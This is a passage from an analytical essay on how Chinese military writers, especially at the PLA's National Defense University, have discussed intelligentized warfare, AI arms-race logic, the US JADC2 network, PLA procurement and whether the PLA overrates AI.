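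"Doctrinal turn" is probably too strong, because the book is a teaching text and other evidence suggests that the PLA's strategy had not changed that much. In December 2024, Chai Wen-chung and Hsieh Pei-shiue, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, still wrote only that the PLA *might* revise its guidelines from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. Mayer does not quote or summarise any passage in the textbook about the United States, so the article cannot show what NDU was teaching about American programmes. Readers could check this in the English translation from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, dated January 2022.

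### The argument for competing

Li's 2018 article contains, in a few paragraphs, the whole case for an arms competition in AI:

1. The United States is moving first.
2. An army that misses a military revolution falls a generation behind.
3. A new technology resets the race, so a latecomer can overtake.
4. China must therefore move now.

Liu Weiqi, writing in the same issue of *PLA Daily* as Hu and Wang and also without a printed affiliation, shared Li's view that the Americans were ahead. Liu thought that first-class armies design their wars in advance and cited the Third Offset as an example, saying the Pentagon had chosen its technologies, made autonomy and AI the foundation, and developed new operational concepts to go with them. Yet Work's memo shows that the Pentagon had carried out far less than it had planned, and Allen wrote in late 2017 that the US military lagged far behind American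 companies in AI. Chinese authors could reasonably say that the United States had announced its intentions first, but it had put much less into service than it had announced.

The fear of a "generational gap" (代差) was based on past military revolutions. In a 2018 article that Iida summarises, Li Shijiang and his co-authors at NDU's Joint Operations College argued that gunpowder had made older armies obsolete, that steam power had then brought mechanized war, and that AI would cause another such revolution.

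The usual reply is that AI improves informatized warfare but does not replace it. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian scholars in Beijing, described current AI in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020) as a tool for processing data according to explicit rules. It makes individual units more capable, lets them form looser networks that are harder to destroy, and speeds up decisions. They wrote that the result is still informatized war, with intelligent units. If they are right, an army that adopted AI late would be at a disadvantage but not helpless. Some PLA authors also stressed continuity. Two at an army infantry college called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare, though Iida found nobody in the PLA who expected AI to have only a minor effect.

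Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who outranked Li and directed the CMC's science and technology commission, also hoped China could overtake the United States. He called military intelligentization "a rare strategic opportunity for our nation to achieve innovation leapfrogging". Kania reported in 2017 that China already saw itself as close to catching up with the United States in AI. But military AI depends on chips, sensors and data networks, so a country that is behind in these information-age technologies starts at a disadvantage. Chai and Hsieh accepted that AI offered China a "window of opportunity", but they did not expect it to reverse the American lead in the short term, partly because of US restrictions on technology.

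Li's fear of a lasting gap and his hope of overtaking are hard to reconcile. If leads last, China should struggle to overtake, and if a new technology wipes them out, missing a revolution is less of a disaster. Li can hold both views only if leads last within one technological generation and disappear at the start of the next. His case therefore depends on AI being a new generation, which Jia and Wang deny. Even if he is right, "move now" doesn't specify what to buy. China could fund research and testing without rushing weapons into service, much as Fan had recommended a selective response to the Third Offset.

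### Warnings, and the American reply

In another *PLA Daily* essay, published on 7 May 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei accepted the pressure to compete but worried that it leads every great power to adopt systems that are not yet reliable, because none dares to fall behind. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither raced.

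They also warned that an enemy could corrupt the data an algorithm depends on, and that opposing systems could interact in ways that cause accidents. Software that quickly picks out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, would give the other side less time to respond and so make it more tempted to strike first. They added that cheap unmanned forces make it easier to start a war, and that a rival might mistake a scouting drone for an attack. According to Kania, Zhu Qichao of NUDT raised similar concerns about speed and error.

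Xu and Yang's evidence partly undermines their comparison. If rushed weapons are as unreliable as they feared, a country might lose by fielding them first. Each side would then do best to hold back if the other did, and would mainly need assurance that the other was doing so. Jia and Wang were less alarmed. They expected AI to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence and leave nuclear stability intact.

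Assurance is hard to get because outsiders cannot see how good military software is. An analyst watching a video of a drone swarm can count the drones but cannot tell how autonomous they are. Kania describes the result as a security dilemma, in which measures one country takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe. She also doubts that "arms race" is the right term, since AI has many separate uses and neither side is simply trying to build more of one weapon.

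American officials and advisers used China's plans much as Li had used the Third Offset. According to the 2018 article translated in Taiwan, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, predicted that China would catch up in AI by 2020, pass the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. According to Kania, concern about China also contributed to the calls for a national strategy that led to the American AI Initiative of February 2019. The Pentagon later stressed AI's growing role in Chinese strategy in an annual report to Congress, which Asia Times linked to fears of an arms race. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) found that the American security establishment was worried about falling behind China.

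NDU writing was itself part of this exchange. Within about two weeks of Li's algorithm essay, The Washington Times presented it as an outline of how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI, though it was one officer's signed opinion. Mayer later cited NDU's 2020 textbook as a reason for Washington to press on with JADC2. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), two civilian scholars in Shanghai, warned in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* that American military AI could set off an arms race. They recommended that China greatly improve its own intelligentized forces while working for international rules. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS.

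## 2020 to 2026: JADC2 as a design to match and a network to break

In *Analysis of Core Abilities and Supporting Techniques in Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2025), Shan Hongchang and Wu Lin of NDU's Joint Operations College broke JADC2 down into 14 abilities in four groups: understanding the situation in every domain, making decisions with the help of AI, controlling forces in action, and supporting them. They also listed the technologies that the US services were developing for it, including a combat cloud, 5G links and a military internet of things. They expected the Americans to verify the design in combat and add more AI. Their abstract would suit an engineer who wanted to build a similar system, and it doesn't mention any weak points in JADC2.

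Shan and Wu, both of NDU, wrote that the US military proposed JADC2 to advance the Third Offset Strategy. They were writing more than ten years after Hagel's announcement and long after American officials had dropped the name. Mayer finds a related emphasis in NDU's 2020 textbook, which describes future war as depending on the use of machine intelligence to gain "decision advantage". Americans use the same phrase to describe JADC2's purpose, but the English wording here is Mayer's, so the match is weak evidence that NDU borrowed the idea.

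### Other Chinese readings

Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang, of the war research institute at AMS, were more critical of the new American plans in PLA Daily on 7 May 2020. They described an Air Force test of December 2019 in which fighters, a Navy destroyer, an Army rocket launcher and an Army radar shared one picture of the battle. They also pointed out that such a force would depend heavily on satellites. They wrote, without naming a source, that the US military gets 95 percent of its reconnaissance, 90 percent of its communications and all its navigation and weather data through space systems.

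Li and Zheng expected JADC2 to run into trouble in practice. Data would multiply in combat, much of it redundant or false, and the network might lack the bandwidth to carry it or any way to check it. American commands were still organised around the separate services, which bought their own equipment and put their own forces first. They ended by asking whether "all-domain" war between great powers might lead to total or nuclear war, and called it a possible Pandora's box.

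*U.S. Army's Multi-Domain Operations Trends from a Project Convergence Perspective*, a Chinese article on the Army's experiments for JADC2, gave the most weight to speed. It concluded that advantages in speed and scale would let American commanders make better decisions than their opponents. In *Analysis of Joint All-Domain Operations*, Chen Xiaoyu and colleagues (2022), who work for a state shipbuilding institute, not the PLA, found uses for AI at every stage from planning an operation to dividing targets among weapons.

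Much of this knowledge came from American publications. Li and Zheng drew on a GAO report, a Congressional Research Service study and remarks by General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In *Investments in the U.S. Military Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2024), Hou Na and Zhang Rui, civilian academics in Beijing, tracked JADC2 spending using the Pentagon's budget request and a report by the American firm Govini. When a Chinese author and an American auditor find the same fault in JADC2, the Chinese author may have taken it from the auditor's report.

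### Why the same network is a model and a target

PLA theorists see modern war as a confrontation between systems. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) write that the PLA would therefore try to paralyse an enemy by striking the nodes that everything else depends on, such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. They cite the Pentagon's view that this "system destruction warfare" is probably the main theory behind how China would fight.

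*Command Confrontation* (Kania 2025), a paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, shows how Chinese officers came to want both to build such a network and to attack one. They saw American-led forces win in the Gulf and Kosovo with the help of information technology, and tried to catch up. They also recognised that a force that fights through a network depends on it, so the PLA prioritised cyber and electronic weapons. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Beijing at first believed was deliberate, made China's leaders speed up these efforts.

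Progress on JADC2 therefore gives a Chinese planner two reasons to study it. A network that lets a destroyer fire at a ship only a satellite has detected makes the destroyer more dangerous and the satellite a more valuable target.

How much an attacker gains depends on the network's layout. A hypothetical force has three sensors and three missile launchers, and any sensor can direct any launcher, which makes nine possible pairs. In a hub network, the six units connect only to a central command post, while in a full mesh each unit connects directly to the other five.

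| | Hub | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Links needed | 6 | 15 |
| Working pairs at the start | 9 | 9 |
| Pairs left after losing one sensor | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs left after the worst single loss | 0 | 6 |
| Fewest nodes an attacker must destroy to stop all firing | 1 | 3 |

Destroying the command post disables the whole hub network, even though all the sensors and launchers survive. To disable the mesh, the attacker has to destroy all three sensors or all three launchers.

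A mesh needs many more links than a hub, however. Connecting *n* units to a hub takes *n* links, while a full mesh takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so 100 units would need 100 links with a hub and 4,950 with a full mesh. Those links use bandwidth, and radio transmissions can reveal where a unit is. A mesh can also pass a false report to every unit. If all the units get their position and time from the same satellites, those satellites are still a single weak point for an attacker to target.

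Americans had similar worries. AFCEA's *Probing the Fragility of JADC2* reported in 2021 that some experts distrusted a plan to give rear commanders continuous contact with front-line sensors and to control weapons through cloud software. Some of the Chinese specialists in Bresnick's survey of journal articles favoured decentralised networks, which are harder to disrupt and can reorganise after jamming or the loss of drones. Kania thinks China has already made its command systems more resilient and redundant than American ones, partly through a large network of underground fibre-optic cables. These cables protect headquarters in China but do little for ships or aircraft far from the coast.

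Li and Zheng's question about nuclear war applies equally to a Chinese plan to paralyse American command. Some of the writers Bresnick read feared that fast cyberattacks could start or widen a war, and that attacks on nuclear command systems could set off a crisis.

### Multi-domain precision warfare

Probasco and colleagues call "multi-domain precision warfare" the PLA's core operational concept, in which the PLA would use AI to help find weak points in an enemy's system of forces and then strike them. Some foreign writers see such plans as a response to JADC2, on thin evidence. Armada International (2023) reported that the PLA planned to "emulate" JADC2. It relied on the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power, which described a Chinese command system covering all domains, and on a comparison with JADC2 by the news site C4ISRNET. Magnuson, in *China Pursues Its Own Version of JADC2*,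 credited the idea to "China watchers" and also quoted a Pentagon report. Probasco and colleagues also take their account of multi-domain precision warfare from the Pentagon.

The claim appears in several places, but it may therefore come from a single source. The Pentagon is well placed to know what the PLA is building, but a similar system need not be a copy. Better evidence would be a PLA document that named JADC2 as the model, or a design choice that made sense only as an imitation. Kania has something close to the second kind of evidence for an older system. She writes that the PLA probably modelled its joint data links on American and NATO ones.

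The concept could also have come out of China's own command programme. Kania traces that programme to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in the missile force. By the early 2000s the PLA had separate systems that could not easily share information, and its General Staff began to develop an integrated command platform for all the services. JADC2 was meant to solve the same problem for the Americans more than a decade later. Any military with long-range missiles and more sensors than its staff can watch would probably want something similar.

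Influence may also have run from China to the United States. Kikuchi Shigeo (2022), in *中国の軍事的脅威に関する認識変化と米軍作戦コンセプトの展開*, a study from Japan's defence research institute, writes that Americans had worried mainly about China's long-range missiles, but came to fear that China would paralyse their operational system to delay a response while it seized Taiwan. Kikuchi argues that the Pentagon developed JADC2 on the assumption that an enemy would disrupt its command. Hyten said that in an October 2020 war game about Taiwan, the American concept "failed miserably" against a team that had studied US forces for 20 years.

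American analysts were soon describing war much as the PLA did. CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020) predicted that opposing "systems of systems" would decide future battles and called for a matching American concept. JADC2 may have made the PLA's work more urgent or influenced parts of its design. But the idea of winning by breaking the enemy's system is older than JADC2 and did not depend on an American model.

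### Recent PLA writing

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, is the broadest recent survey of PLA writing on AI. It reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025, and covers 16 academic journals, PLA news coverage and public statements by senior officers. The researchers added journals to their list as they went, and had only an abstract or summary for some articles. None of the 16 journals carries NDU's name, and much of the material is engineering research, so the survey is a better guide to what PLA laboratories are working on than to what NDU teaches.

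The authors in RAND's sample were mainly interested in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They wanted to:

- use AI at each step
- combine information from different domains
- coordinate groups of drones
- move data faster and more reliably

Chen Jianxi, of NDU's Joint Operations College, wrote about the design of intelligentized warfare in *PLA Daily* in October 2024. According to RAND, Chen considers AI essential for combining large amounts of live information from several domains. JADC2 is meant to combine information in this way, but RAND does not report that Chen mentioned it.

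Two officers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, came closer to the American idea in January 2025. In their "order dispatch" model, software would publish a live list of targets, compare the available weapons and assign the strikes, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers, so commanders would not decide in advance which weapon should hit which target. This is very close to what Pentagon officials meant by connecting "any sensor to any shooter", as Vergun (2022) reported in *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control*.

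PLA authors also discussed generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found *PLA Daily* articles from 2023 that proposed using such models to analyse data for commanders, write training scenarios and produce disinformation. In one forecast, models would first help officers learn from past wars, then draft entire operational plans, and eventually dominate decisions in battle. Other authors objected that ChatGPT only predicted the next word and would give random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. Their objections concerned 2023 models, which are now far out of date. In March 2025 Hu Jianxin was still warning in *PLA Daily* about AI "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact.

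Chinese commentary on American military AI was often hostile. In February 2025, after Google loosened its limits on military uses of AI, an official PLA social media account warned the United States against opening Pandora's box, the image Li and Zheng had used five years earlier. Shi Haiming and colleagues at NUDT argued in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. All these texts predate Operation Epic Fury, so they don't show what PLA authors thought of Maven's part in it.

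RAND found little in the PLA literature about escalation or loss of control over AI, while Bresnick and Takagi both found a good deal. This is most likely because they read different things. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would turn up authors who worry about escalation. Takagi read military theory in a newspaper, and RAND read engineers writing about radar and flight paths. RAND adds that the PLA may keep sensitive discussions in internal journals or leave them to civilians.

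RAND found "only conceptual discussions" of faster decisions and drone cooperation in PLA publications, and no evidence of practical use. It also mentions a January 2026 programme on Chinese state television about NUDT tests in which one operator could control more than 200 drones. The programme aired after the period RAND surveyed, and a televised test does not show that the system would work in combat under jamming.

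### Contracts and obstacles

Procurement records are a useful check on this theory because they show what the PLA has tried to buy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The number rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. State defence groups and research institutes with long-standing military ties were the top suppliers. But almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that reported no state ownership.

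The 2,090 notices that gave a value total only $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The ceiling on the Pentagon's contract for the Maven Smart System alone is more than twice that total. This comparison does not show that the United States is outspending China on military AI, because the Chinese figures leave out classified contracts, and McFaul and colleagues do not claim that the public ones are representative. The notices do show many purchases from many suppliers, in a category broad enough to include virtual reality and logistics software.

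Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage, using more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Several match the ambitions in the journals. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for a "collaborative tactical cloud" with fast, reliable communications. Many others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counteract American space systems. The PLA was therefore seeking both its own network and tools to use against the American one. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check its interpretation. The same three researchers wrote about China's military AI for a wider audience in *China's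 AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026).

Chinese specialists have been frank about the obstacles to military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed barriers to developing or using it. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59. NUDT was the most common affiliation, and NDU was not among the leading ones. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead.

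Their complaints about the PLA resemble what Li and Zheng said about the Americans. Sensors often could not send their data to a processing centre in real time, and drone video strained the available bandwidth. The services had trouble sharing data, and developers worked without common standards. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military records were still on paper. Some authors doubted that exercises were intense enough to make up for the PLA's lack of combat data.

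Bresnick treats recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, so the survey may slightly overstate the PLA's problems. This reading is reasonable because researchers could get into trouble for criticising the PLA openly, but they may also recommend better sensors simply to win funding for them. The articles are also several years old, but RAND's later sample still includes complaints about scarce data and weak communications, along with a newer concern that officers do not understand AI well enough to question its advice.

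### Does the PLA overrate AI?

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, published his answer in a journal of the US NDU. He reviewed about 370 military theory articles that *PLA Daily* printed in 2023 and found that 132 mentioned intelligentization. Decision-making was the use discussed most often, in 40 articles. He wrongly states that the 2017 Party congress did not mention intelligentization, an error that makes the enthusiasm of 2023 look newer than it was.

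Takagi criticises the PLA's expectations of AI by comparing them with early theories of air power. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers expected bombers to win wars alone by terrorising civilians. In the Second World War no country surrendered because of bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and better anti-aircraft guns. Takagi thinks theories that expect one technology to decide a war usually fail in this way, and he sees a similar risk in PLA authors who admit the faults of present-day AI but still expect it to bring new forms of warfare. They argue that many problems of conventional warfare may then stop mattering, much as the horse manure on London's streets stopped being a problem when cars replaced horses.

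The best reply uses Takagi's own evidence. PLA authors wrote at length about bad data, enemy deception, loss of control and accidental escalation, and several insisted that people would remain decisive. Small contracts with short deadlines are also consistent with a buyer that is still finding out what works. High hopes for AI are not unique to China either. Takagi notes that Robert Work suggested in 2017 that AI might change the nature of war itself. Takagi also offers Germany as a counterexample to Douhet. It worked out its ideas for armoured warfare in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive, and in 1940 it defeated a French army that had more and better tanks.

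This reply answers the charge of naivety better than the charge of overconfidence. Officers who know the risks can still press ahead because Xi has made intelligentization a priority. Essays and small contracts also can't show whether the PLA's systems would work against an enemy that jams and deceives them. RAND recommends watching PLA exercises and which units receive new uncrewed systems, since that is where the PLA would have to collect the data it lacks.
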